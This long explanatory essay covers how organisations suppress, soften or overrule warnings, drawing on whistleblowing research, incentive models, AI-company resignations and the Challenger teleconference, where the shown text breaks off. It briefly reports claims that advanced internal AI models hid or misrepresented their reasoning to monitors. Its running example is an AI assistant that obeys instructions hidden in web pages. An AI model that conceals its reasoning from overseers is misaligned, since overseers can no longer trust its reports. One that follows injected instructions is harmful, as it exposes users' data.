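# Suppression of bad news inside organisations: dissent, whistleblowing, Silicon Valley Bank and AI companies

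## What it means to suppress bad news

An organisation suppresses bad news when its actions or internal pressures keep a warning of serious harm or loss from people who need it. Those people may be its own executives, a regulator, its customers or the public. This happens in very different kinds of organisation. *Dissenting Opinions*, a NASA safety briefing, acknowledges that in some of the US space agency's past mishaps and tragedies, people held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after nobody acted in time on warnings already on file. Employees at the companies that build the most capable AI systems now describe dangers that outsiders cannot see.

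The vocabulary for all this comes from several disciplines and overlaps badly, so it helps to fix the terms on one small case.

### One finding and five places it can stop

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching an AI assistant that can use a customer's web browser to read email, fill in forms and pay bills. The main danger is that the assistant might obey instructions hidden in a web page, such as an order to forward the customer's inbox to a stranger. The safety team has run 1,000 trial attacks, and four succeeded, a rate of 0.4%. A tester then notices that all 1,000 came from a list that the engineers had also used to train the assistant, so it may only have learned to resist the attacks on that list. The tester writes 40 new attacks over a weekend, and six of them work, a rate of 15%.

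The tester now has a risk finding, which is evidence or a reasoned judgement, held by someone in an organisation, that something the organisation does may cause serious harm or loss. A risk finding may be wrong. Forty attacks is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Even the low end is more than fifteen times the official figure. To do any good, the finding has to get through five stages: noticing, reporting, assessing, deciding and disclosing.

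If the tester had had a busier weekend, there would have been no new attacks, and the company would have launched on the 0.4% figure. Nobody would have suppressed anything, because there would have been no finding to suppress. Taking care not to look is a different fault, though arguably one as bad. Noticing a problem also takes judgement. *Organizational Dissidence*, the 1985 paper by Near and Miceli that supplied the most widely used definition of whistleblowing, describes four decisions in sequence. The observer decides whether something is wrong and whether to report it, then the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the observer. Six out of forty is ambiguous evidence, and Near and Miceli expect people to see wrongdoing more readily when the evidence is clear.

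At the reporting stage, the tester can stay silent, which means not passing on a risk finding that they have. The tester can also soften the finding, which means passing it on in a form that makes it look smaller or less certain than they think it is. For example, the tester might write that the team could usefully extend its coverage of new attacks after launch, which is true but will alarm nobody. Softening is judged against the author's own belief, so a tester who considers the matter minor and says so has not softened anything, even if things turn out badly.

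If the tester reports the matter plainly, someone competent has to assess it by rerunning the attacks and judging whether ordinary criminals could write them. This stage tends to fail quietly, for example when the report goes to a manager who plans to read it after the launch, or to a committee that doesn't meet until next month. The company can later prove that it received the finding, even though no one acted on it.

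Suppose instead that the finding reaches the launch board, the board decides to go ahead, and the tester tells the board that this is a mistake. The tester is now dissenting, which means openly disagreeing with a decision to the people who make it, rather than only giving them information. Some organisations have a formal process for dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissenter can take it up level by level, as far as the head of the agency.

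Disclosing means telling people outside the company. When the company publishes a safety summary, it can print both figures or only the 0.4%. Printing only the 0.4% is suppression, which here means action or pressure by an organisation that keeps a risk finding from people who need it, whether or not anyone planned it. Suppression can also happen before the board meets, for example if a head of product tells the tester to leave the 40 new attacks out of the report.

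The tester may then go around the chain of command, for example to a regulator or the board's audit committee. This is whistleblowing, which means that an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, outside the normal chain of command. Scholars disagree about exactly what counts. Near and Miceli include former employees, and they count a complaint made inside the organisation if it goes to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Other writers reserve the word for going outside. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to business ethics, calls the inside version "internal reporting", and this is what the great majority of people try. It also warns that when organisations punish internal reports, bad practices usually get worse until somebody calls the press or a government agency. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, uses a definition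 that requires the whistleblower to suffer for the disclosure. It is better to leave suffering out of the definition, because otherwise nobody can ask how often whistleblowers suffer. Danger should stay in, because launching a product with a badly tested safeguard may break no law.

Retaliation is harm that a company does to an employee because the employee made a report, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of shares. A dismissal that follows a report but has a real and unrelated cause is not retaliation, and companies that do retaliate seldom say so. Employees whose job is to find faults have little extra protection. Near and Miceli cite a US Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts as an official duty and then alleged an involuntary transfer.

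### Four things that resemble suppression

Organisations often have good reasons for not changing their plans after a warning, but a tester whose warning didn't stop a launch may not be able to tell whether the reason was a good one.

The manager and the person reporting a problem may honestly disagree about the evidence. The head of testing might look at the six successful attacks and think them too ingenious to occur in real life. Near and Miceli recognise that management may see nothing wrong where the reporter does, because one side knows more or the two sides judge by different rules. Under an old NASA procedure, the *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides produce a single memorandum that defines the issue, lists the facts both accept, and gives each position with its reasons. A representative of each view approves the text, which goes to the next level of management, with notice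 to the level above that. A good test of suppression, then, is whether the losing side would sign the account of its view that went up. If only the manager's version went up, the manager has suppressed the finding, even if the manager was right about the attacks. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* exclude objections that amount to "I would prefer…", so the board need not hear from a tester who would merely have run the project differently.

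Every launch carries some risk, and a board can knowingly accept this one. If its members read the 15% figure and launch with the assistant blocked from making payments until engineers have fixed the problem, they have done their job, even if something goes wrong later. This is not suppression as long as the person who accepted the risk had the authority to do so, knew the finding in its original, unsoftened form, and recorded the reasons. Without that record, nobody can check a later claim that the risk was weighed. NASA's governance handbook (2020) makes every employee responsible for documenting and communicating concerns, and commits leaders to communicating their decisions and the rationale for them. But a board can only accept a risk to the company's own money on the company's behalf. Customers whose inboxes may leak have not agreed to that risk, and a well-reasoned decision to launch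 does not settle whether they should be told about the 15%.

Confidentiality is a harder case. The company has an excellent reason not to publish the text of the six attacks, since thieves could copy it. Customers' privacy and trade secrets can also justify withholding information. A restriction is acceptable if it covers the sensitive detail but not the finding itself, and if someone able to act still learns enough to do so. A statement that the test list overlapped with the training data, and that fresh attacks succeed far more often, gives a thief almost nothing. Companies can sometimes publish a lot even in a delicate field. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and said that neither affected any system in use.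 If the attacks had worked on live systems, it would also have been acceptable to tell the people who maintain those systems first and the public later. The line is not always so easy to draw. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

Bad news can also get lost because there is too much to read. The tester's note might be one of 900 open items in a tracking system that two people manage. AI companies face this on a larger scale; Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI and other firms are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If reassuring and alarming notes get lost at the same rate, the system is overloaded. If notes that threaten a launch date get lost more often, or if the tester sends a reminder with "15%" in the subject line and still hears nothing,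 overload no longer explains the silence. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a company is suppressing bad news if it has known for years that its tracker loses serious items and hasn't fixed it.

### Why suppression needs no conspiracy

In the invented company, the finding can be suppressed without anyone intending it. The tester writes that the overlap "probably invalidates" the safety result. The team lead, who has not seen the 40 attacks, changes this to "may overstate". The programme manager, short of space, writes "further testing planned". The slide that reaches the launch board shows a green box and the figure 0.4%. Each person could defend their edit and nobody has lied, but the board does not learn that the overlap probably invalidates the result.

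Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, called the widespread withholding of information about problems a "collective-level phenomenon", meaning that one employee's timidity does not explain it. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same work, traces it to managers' fear of negative feedback and to beliefs they seldom state: that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who hold these beliefs ask for less criticism and create fewer ways to give it. Employees conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless, and may leave out bad news even when management asks directly. Management then mistakes their silence for consensus. Rumour adds to the fear of speaking up: if somebody objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events, rightly or wrongly, and soon everyone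 believes that objectors are punished. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. MBA students are not a random sample, but the figure is too high for a few tyrannical bosses to explain.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations partly by how they treat people who bring bad news. Geraghty's *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces a version of the typology in which power-oriented organisations "shoot" messengers, rule-oriented ones neglect them and performance-oriented ones train them. Unlike shooting, neglect requires no intent, but it leaves decision-makers just as uninformed.

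This sense of "suppress" is broader than the ordinary one, which implies intent. The broad sense has drawbacks, because it can make decent managers sound like villains, and intent matters a great deal to blame and to the law. But an investigator who looks only for a plot will clear the company with the green box on its slide, and the same thing will happen with its next product. The broad sense still requires action or pressure by the organisation. If a shy tester says nothing to a boss who would have welcomed the news, nobody has suppressed it.

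### Leaving, speaking and staying

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what the tester can do. When an organisation gets worse, its members, like the customers of a firm whose product has declined, can leave (exit) or complain and try to put things right (voice). Exit works through markets. It is clean and quick, but management learns from it only that something is wrong, not what. Voice is closer to politics, and it takes more effort but gives management more detail. Loyalty, the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave, affects the choice between them. Loyal members stay longer and so have more reason to speak, at least while they believe that speaking might work, and management has more reason to listen if it knows that they could still leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the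 organisation then loses its best-informed complaints. Later writers added neglect, in which people neither leave nor speak and slowly stop caring.

People can also combine exit with voice. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* recounts two resignations in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a newspaper essay against putting advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee replied in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." None of the three is a clear case of whistleblowing. A general fear, even a well-founded one, gives a regulator little to check, and the press had already reported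 OpenAI's interest in advertising. Coxon made public a worry that colleagues had long shared among themselves. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, urged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying", which is close to Hirschman's idea of loyalty.

### Who knows about AI risk

Coxon's former employer, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are independent organisations that test a developer's models or safeguards with its permission, so what they can find depends on what the developer agrees to show them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, argues that under voluntary rules a developer "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

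Employees hold much of the knowledge because the strongest models are still inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some of the sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. The sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the models or to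 someone who has such access.

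## Why bad news is withheld or softened on its way up

Senior managers depend on employees for bad news almost as much as outsiders do. The chief executive of the company with the AI assistant does not run safety tests, and will learn about the six successful attacks only if somebody passes the news up. Psychologists have been studying why people so often don't for more than fifty years. Economists add that an ordinary bonus scheme can make it sensible to hide a failing project.

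### A dislike of delivering bad news

People are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, even when they had no part in causing it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier work had not ruled out other explanations, such as messengers' worry about how they would look. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude the recipient's past behaviour towards the messenger, any working relationship between them, any link between the messenger and the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still reluctant to pass on bad news. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) also called the effect robust.

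*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (Levine and Frank, 1979) also provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The message on each card was either good or bad for the recipient, and either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and in Madrid they showed no such pattern. The finders had no career at stake, so fear of a boss can't fully explain the reluctance to pass on bad news. It is far from certain that the result about importance carries over to companies, but if it does, people will be most reluctant to report bad news when withholding it does the most harm.

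People may withhold bad news because they don't want to be seen delivering it, or because they don't want to upset anyone. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, varied the news and whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were most reluctant to share the news when it was bad, and the channel made no difference. The researchers thought a private fear of distressing the recipient explained this better than a concern for appearances. If they are right, giving a tester an online form instead of a meeting with the head of product won't by itself remove the reluctance.

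But messengers do have reason to worry about being disliked. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people see an innocent bearer of bad news, and *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In one, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a second assistant only read it out. Participants who lost found the second assistant less likeable than winners did. In another, participants imagined that one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and a second nurse booked their next appointment. When the news was bad, they thought less of the nurse who gave it, but not of the nurse who booked the appointment.

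In one experiment, participants bet on whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or an even number of words. Those who guessed wrong missed out on 50 cents, and they tended to think that the assistant who told them had been hoping they would lose. John and colleagues suggest that people dislike the messenger partly because they try to make sense of bad luck by looking for someone responsible. Recipients disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected and less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

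The stakes in these experiments were small, and the main measure was how much participants liked the messenger, not whether they would dismiss one. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a real company. It could be weaker because a boss who has worked with the tester for years knows more about the tester's motives than a participant knows about those of a stranger with a slip of paper. It could be stronger because the tester is partly responsible for the disruption. Nobody asked for the 40 new attacks, and the launch would be going smoothly if the tester hadn't spent the weekend on them.

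### Fear, futility and manners

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about their own jobs, for 25 to 45 minutes each. The employees were recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them, the 85% mentioned earlier, had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. They most often felt unable to raise the incompetence or poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed closely by problems with how the organisation ran.

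Most people gave more than one reason for staying silent. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on, ten thought that speaking would change nothing, and nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Eight wanted to spare somebody else, in one case a predecessor who was about to retire. The order of these reasons is not reliable. The sample was small and fairly young, everyone in it had volunteered, and they were reconstructing decisions from memory. The researchers agreed on how to classify the reasons only 82.5% of the time, which is enough disagreement to change a count of nine to eleven. They argue that embarrassment would have led people to under-report their silence, since MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

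Being labelled a troublemaker can harm an employee even if nobody sets out to punish them. Milliken and colleagues suggest how, in what they admit is speculative theory. Once co-workers see someone as a troublemaker, they trust that person less, invite them to fewer discussions and cooperate with them less readily. The person's work gets harder to do well, their career suffers, and the label starts to look deserved. Employees may therefore still fear the label even if their manager promises never to retaliate and keeps that promise.

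Employees may stay silent out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile. Frightened employees expect managers to react badly to a warning, while those who think it futile expect no reaction at all. An anonymous hotline may help someone who is afraid, but an employee who believes that nobody reads the reports has no reason to use it. That employee needs to see that past warnings changed something, which would do little to reassure a colleague who saw the person who gave them treated badly. To find out which problem it has, a company can ask staff whether they would report a danger if nobody could identify them, and whether they would report it if they knew that someone would act on it.

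Employees with little power have reason both to fear speaking up and to think it pointless, because they are easy to punish and easy to ignore. Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See of New York University and Caitlin Pan of SIM University studied this through a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key part in silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that feeling powerless mattered much less when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. So an individual manager can do something about the problem without reorganising the company.

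Employees sometimes keep quiet because speaking up seems inappropriate, rather than because they are afraid or think it would be futile. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or out of place. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then ran surveys. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes them as saying that people who kept quiet sometimes felt no intense fear, only "a sense of inappropriateness".

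*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary of the same work, lists five such beliefs, which together helped explain silence that other factors did not. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they are criticising. They think that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that it is wrong to go over the boss's head or to embarrass the boss. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers. Any of these beliefs may be true of a particular boss, but an employee who acts on one never finds out, because the only way to test it is to speak up anyway.

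The belief about solid data is probably the most dangerous of the five for risk findings. Waiting for more data is professional caution in most matters, but early evidence of danger is nearly always thin. A tester with six successes in 40 attacks could reasonably want to run 400 before telling anyone, but by the time those results are in, the assistant will have been paying customers' bills for a month.

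### What a low number of reports means

If people withhold bad news this readily, a manager who hears little of it cannot conclude that little is going wrong. The best-known example is Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they recorded more. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others kept quiet because they expected blame. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes and probably were not making more of them.

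The sample was only eight units, and no one can be sure how many errors each made, because the counts depended partly on what staff would disclose. But the argument doesn't depend on the hospital data. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 200 and reports 20%. The first files 80 reports and the second 40, so an executive who ranks units by fewest reports will praise the more dangerous one. If the ranking affects pay, the first unit will soon learn to file fewer. A count of reports is useful only alongside a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to speak, such as an audit of randomly chosen cases. Serious injuries can also help, because they are hard to hide. A unit with several injuries and no near misses on file has almost certainly had near misses that nobody reported.

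Edmondson's later work made "psychological safety" the usual term for what the open units had, a shared belief within a team that nobody will suffer for admitting a mistake, asking a question or raising a problem. Many researchers and consultants have since taken up the idea. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, found 158 papers on speaking up and silence in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. According to an earlier review with the same title, psychological safety is more closely linked to raising problems than to making suggestions. This would be expected if safety matters most for unwelcome messages, and it means that frequent suggestions from staff are poor evidence that they are also reporting bad news.

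The link between feeling safe and speaking up is better established than any precise estimate of how often people stay silent. Much of the evidence is people's own accounts of when they kept quiet, and nobody has independently counted the warnings they never gave. Morrison also defines voice narrowly, as informal upward communication meant to improve things, which excludes both whistleblowing and complaints among colleagues. This literature therefore mostly concerns everyday matters, and it is unclear whether an engineer who won't mention a clumsy workflow would also stay silent about a lethal fault.

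In theory, managers could discourage employees from withholding bad news by treating every missing report as a bad one. Anyone with tolerable news would then share it, and soon only people with the very worst news would have any reason to keep quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* tested this idea with a simple laboratory game between a sender, who has private information, and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

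### Four layers of management

A modest amount of filtering by each manager can remove most warnings before they reach the top. Suppose that there are four layers of management between the tester and the chief executive, and that each passes on 80% of the warnings it receives. Of 100 warnings, 80 get past the first layer, 64 past the second, 51 past the third and 41 past the fourth:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

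Each manager in this chain passes on 80% of warnings, but the chief executive hears fewer than half. The 80% figure is invented. Some filtering is good, because a manager who forwarded every worry would be no use to anybody. The loss matters to the extent that the 59 missing warnings include real dangers.

So silence at the top is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one project in ten has a serious flaw that someone at the bottom has noticed and reported, and there are no false alarms. If every warning reached the chief executive, hearing nothing would mean the project had no such flaw. If only 41% of warnings arrive, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 6%. That is some reassurance, but not enough to justify a launch if the flaw could empty customers' bank accounts.

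Multiplying the four rates is correct only if they are independent, meaning that each manager is equally likely to pass on any warning, whatever it is about and whatever happened to it lower down. Real companies don't meet this condition. Suppose 50 of the 100 warnings are easy to fix, and all managers pass them on. The other 50 threaten a launch date, and each manager passes on 60% of those that reach them. The first manager still forwards 80 of the 100, as before. About 56 now reach the chief executive, so the chain appears to work better, but only six or seven of them are about launch dates. Because the chief executive regularly hears bad news, they may well conclude that employees are frank, even though most warnings about launch dates never arrive.

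Softening, by contrast, makes the next manager less likely to pass a warning on, so the later rates fall below 80% and fewer than 41 warnings arrive. The programme manager who reads that a problem "may overstate" the safety of a product has less reason to forward it than one who reads that it "probably invalidates" the result.

Independence also matters at the bottom of the chain, where several people often know the same thing. If five testers had each noticed the overlap between the test attacks and the training data, and each had an 80% chance of reporting it regardless of the others, the chance that all five would stay silent would be about one in 3,000. But 26 of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about staying silent indicated that their colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. The colleagues had the same boss and had heard the same stories.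 If five testers share one belief about what happens to people who complain, the chance that they all stay silent is much closer to the 20% chance for a single tester than to one in 3,000.

### Paying for success and paying for warnings

So far the 80% has come out of thin air. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask why a rational manager would withhold a warning in the first place, and what it would cost the company to change that. Their model has two people, a boss and a manager, and runs in this order:

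1. The boss announces how the manager's pay will depend on what happens.
2. The manager decides how hard to work, which the boss can't see.
3. The manager privately learns how likely the project is to succeed.
4. The manager tells the boss how likely that is, truthfully or not.
5. The boss cancels the project or lets it run. If it runs, everyone sees the result, and then the boss pays the manager.

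Suppose the project earns $10 million if it succeeds and loses $10 million if it fails. It is worth continuing if the chance of success is above 50%. (In general, if success earns *G* and failure loses *B*, the break-even chance is *B*/(*B* + *G*).) The manager gets a $150,000 bonus if the project succeeds and nothing otherwise, and has just learned that the chance of success is 20%.

If the manager admits this, the boss cancels the project and the manager gets no bonus. If the manager reports that all is well, the manager still has a one-in-five chance of a $150,000 bonus, worth $30,000 on average. So the manager hides the news, and the company continues a project that will lose it $6 million on average. Anyone who responds to the bonus as the company intended will do the same, even if they are neither a coward nor a crook.

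The obvious remedy is to pay managers for warnings. If the boss offers slightly more than $30,000 for a warning that leads to a cancellation, a manager who sees a 20% chance of success will come forward. One who sees an 80% chance won't, because running the project is worth $120,000 to them. The boss doesn't have to check anyone's honesty, because telling the truth is in each manager's interest. The payment for a warning has to equal the success bonus multiplied by the chance of success below which the boss wants to be warned. Levitt and Snyder show that the boss loses nothing by always paying the most for success, less for a cancellation after an honest warning, and the least for a failure without warning.

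Suppose a project can be promising, with an 80% chance of success, troubled, with a 20% chance, or hopeless, with no chance. If the manager works hard, 60% of projects are promising, 20% are troubled and 20% are hopeless. If the manager coasts, 30% are promising, 20% are troubled and 50% are hopeless. Because hard work is unpleasant, the manager will do it only if it raises the average bonus by at least $36,000. The table compares three pay schemes.

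| Pay scheme | Average bonus if working hard | Average bonus if coasting | Gain from working hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 for success, nothing for a warning | $78,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| $150,000 for success, $30,000 for a warning | $84,000 | $57,000 | $27,000 |
| $200,000 for success, $40,000 for a warning | $112,000 | $76,000 | $36,000 |

Under the first scheme, the manager works hard and hides bad news. Under the second, the manager is honest but stops working hard, because a hopeless project now earns the manager $30,000 instead of nothing. The third scheme restores the reward for effort by raising both payments, and costs the company $34,000 more per project than the first.

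On these numbers, the company should clearly pay. Cancelling the troubled and hopeless projects saves it an average of $3.2 million per project started, roughly a hundred times the extra cost. The concern about rewarding failure is valid in principle but trivial in this example. It becomes serious when bonuses are large compared with what the company stands to lose, or when the project depends heavily on effort that nobody can observe.

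Levitt and Snyder show that a boss can get truthful warnings without weakening the manager's incentive to work, as long as the boss leaves the project alone. The boss might, for example, use the news to license a rival technology that will be valuable if the company's own project fails. The project still runs to its end, so the boss can reward the manager according to the result, and the manager's pay need not depend on the warning. If the boss cancels the project, nobody learns how it would have turned out, and a hard worker with bad luck looks the same as someone who made little effort. Milder interventions also make the result weaker evidence of effort. Levitt and Snyder's examples include adding resources to a project and even a well-timed phone call. Unfortunately, bosses usually ask for warnings so that they can change the project.

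It also follows, more strangely, that the boss should promise in advance to let some losing projects run. A project with a 49% chance of success loses only $200,000 on average, so cancelling it saves little. But to hear about such projects, the boss must offer 49% of the success bonus for a warning, and must pay the same to managers whose projects are hopeless. That costs more than letting the 49% projects run. The promise is hard to keep, because once the boss hears that a project has a 49% chance, cancelling it is the better choice. If managers expect the boss to break the promise, the arrangement can work so badly that the boss does better not to ask for warnings at all. Some bosses who say "don't bring me problems" may have a reason like this, though probably not many.

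The model also helps explain who is likely to be candid. Levitt and Snyder point out that outside auditors and consultants have no reason to hide problems they did not create. But once their own work is in question, as when an auditor has missed a fraud, they have the same motive for silence as anyone else. In the invented company, the engineers who compiled the list of attacks have a similar motive not to report that it was useless. Levitt and Snyder see no need to worry about whether airline pilots will report a faulty aircraft, because the pilots would be flying in it themselves.

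Levitt and Snyder acknowledge that a lack of data prevents them from testing their theory directly, and their real-world examples are not always consistent. They explain the punitive culture of police departments by suggesting that a police chief may gain little from early news of what officers are doing. Yet their introduction cites the police beating of Rodney King, which eventually led to riots in Los Angeles, as a case where early warning would have been valuable. A larger limitation is that the $10 million loss in the example falls on the company. If an AI assistant leaks customers' inboxes, much of the loss falls on the customers. A boss who counts only the company's share will pay too little for warnings and cancel too few launches, and even a perfect bonus scheme would not correct this, because it would bring in only the news that the boss wants.

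People may hide bad news to keep their jobs, just as they may to earn a bonus. *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun, 2019) describes an agent who can hide bad news from their evaluator at some cost, and who does so only when it will keep them in the job significantly longer. If a single piece of bad news would prove the agent incompetent, agents with the highest reputations always hide it, while those with lower reputations hide it less often or not at all. This also hurts competent agents, because an evaluator who knows that agents hide bad news has less reason to trust a clean record. The model implies that a board has more reason to scrutinise a star executive who has never reported a serious problem than a mediocre one who reports them every quarter.

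### Agreeing with the boss

A bonus for success works only if somebody eventually finds out whether the project succeeded. For a lot of work inside companies, that never becomes clear. In safety testing, for example, a year without a disaster looks much the same whether the tests were excellent or the company was lucky. Managers then have to judge their staff by opinion, which creates a different temptation.

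Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the reasoning. A boss wants to know some number and already has a rough estimate. An employee can produce a better estimate by working at it. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can check the employee's work only by comparing the two estimates. Paying the employee more when the estimates are close encourages effort, because careful estimates tend to be near the truth and the boss's is probably near it too, but it also gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

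Suppose the tester's evidence suggests that 15% of new attacks succeed, and the head of testing will judge the tester's competence by comparing the reported figure with a private hunch. If the tester has no idea what the hunch is, 15% is the best figure to report. Then the tester hears over lunch that the head of testing considers the assistant almost unbreakable. The tester's best guess at the hunch drops to, say, 5%, and 5% becomes the figure most likely to earn a good review, though nobody has asked the tester to lie. The tester may even feel that it is sensible to give some weight to an experienced person's view. Because that is true up to a point, testers can find it very hard to notice that they are softening their own results.

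In Levitt and Snyder's model, a manager hides a failing project to keep a chance of a bonus, and paying for warnings solves the problem. The same payment would do little in Prendergast's model, because the boss can judge a warning only against their own opinion, which the employee is already trying to match. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to drop incentive pay in such jobs so that workers stay honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Paying safety testers a fixed salary can therefore encourage them to give their real opinion.

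Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to tell the truth. This is a good answer to the claim that the two goals must conflict, but it helps less in practice, where nobody designed the reward for agreeing with the boss, which is usually a warmer relationship and a better chance of promotion.

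*Why Yes Men* raises an objection that seems stronger. If Prendergast were right about what bosses want, they would hide their opinions until the employee had reported, since announcing an opinion early ruins the report as a check on it. But real bosses who have yes-men let everybody know what they think. The post suggests they do this because they have bosses of their own. A head of testing whose staff all disagree with them looks foolish to the executive above, so they want agreement and the appearance of having sought independent views. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the green box on the launch slide rather well. It also implies that the layers' opinions are even less independent than the four-layer calculation assumed.

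There is at least some evidence that agreeing with superiors helps people's careers. *Set up for a Fall*, a study of flattery towards corporate leaders, reviews field research that links ingratiating behaviour to better performance evaluations and higher pay. Managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive of a large company were also more likely to get that chief executive's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. Older studies of what subordinates tell their superiors support this too, though less consistently. Milliken and colleagues conclude from them that people filter information most heavily when they want to be promoted and don't trust their supervisor. Companies often put such people in charge of their most important projects.

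The easiest precaution is for the boss to say nothing until the estimate is in writing. It would be worth trying in the invented company, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because the launch is two weeks away and the tester can work out which number the head of product is hoping for without a conversation over lunch.

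## Dissent that is heard and overruled

Sometimes the people in charge listen to a warning that they are about to make a dangerous mistake, but go ahead anyway. This is different from suppressing the warning, although the two are easy to confuse if disaster follows. The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which did involve suppression, but not quite where most people look for it.

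### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had argued that the weather was too cold to go ahead. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the argument from the testimony of people on both sides.

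Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's tests suggested that the second ring was a reliable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on the company's seal team, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He feared that the first ring would seal too late, when the second could no longer help.

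The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). At 8:45 that evening, 34 people joined a teleconference from Utah, Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The Rogers Commission later noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The engineers' main evidence was the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F. Its boosters came back with jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F.

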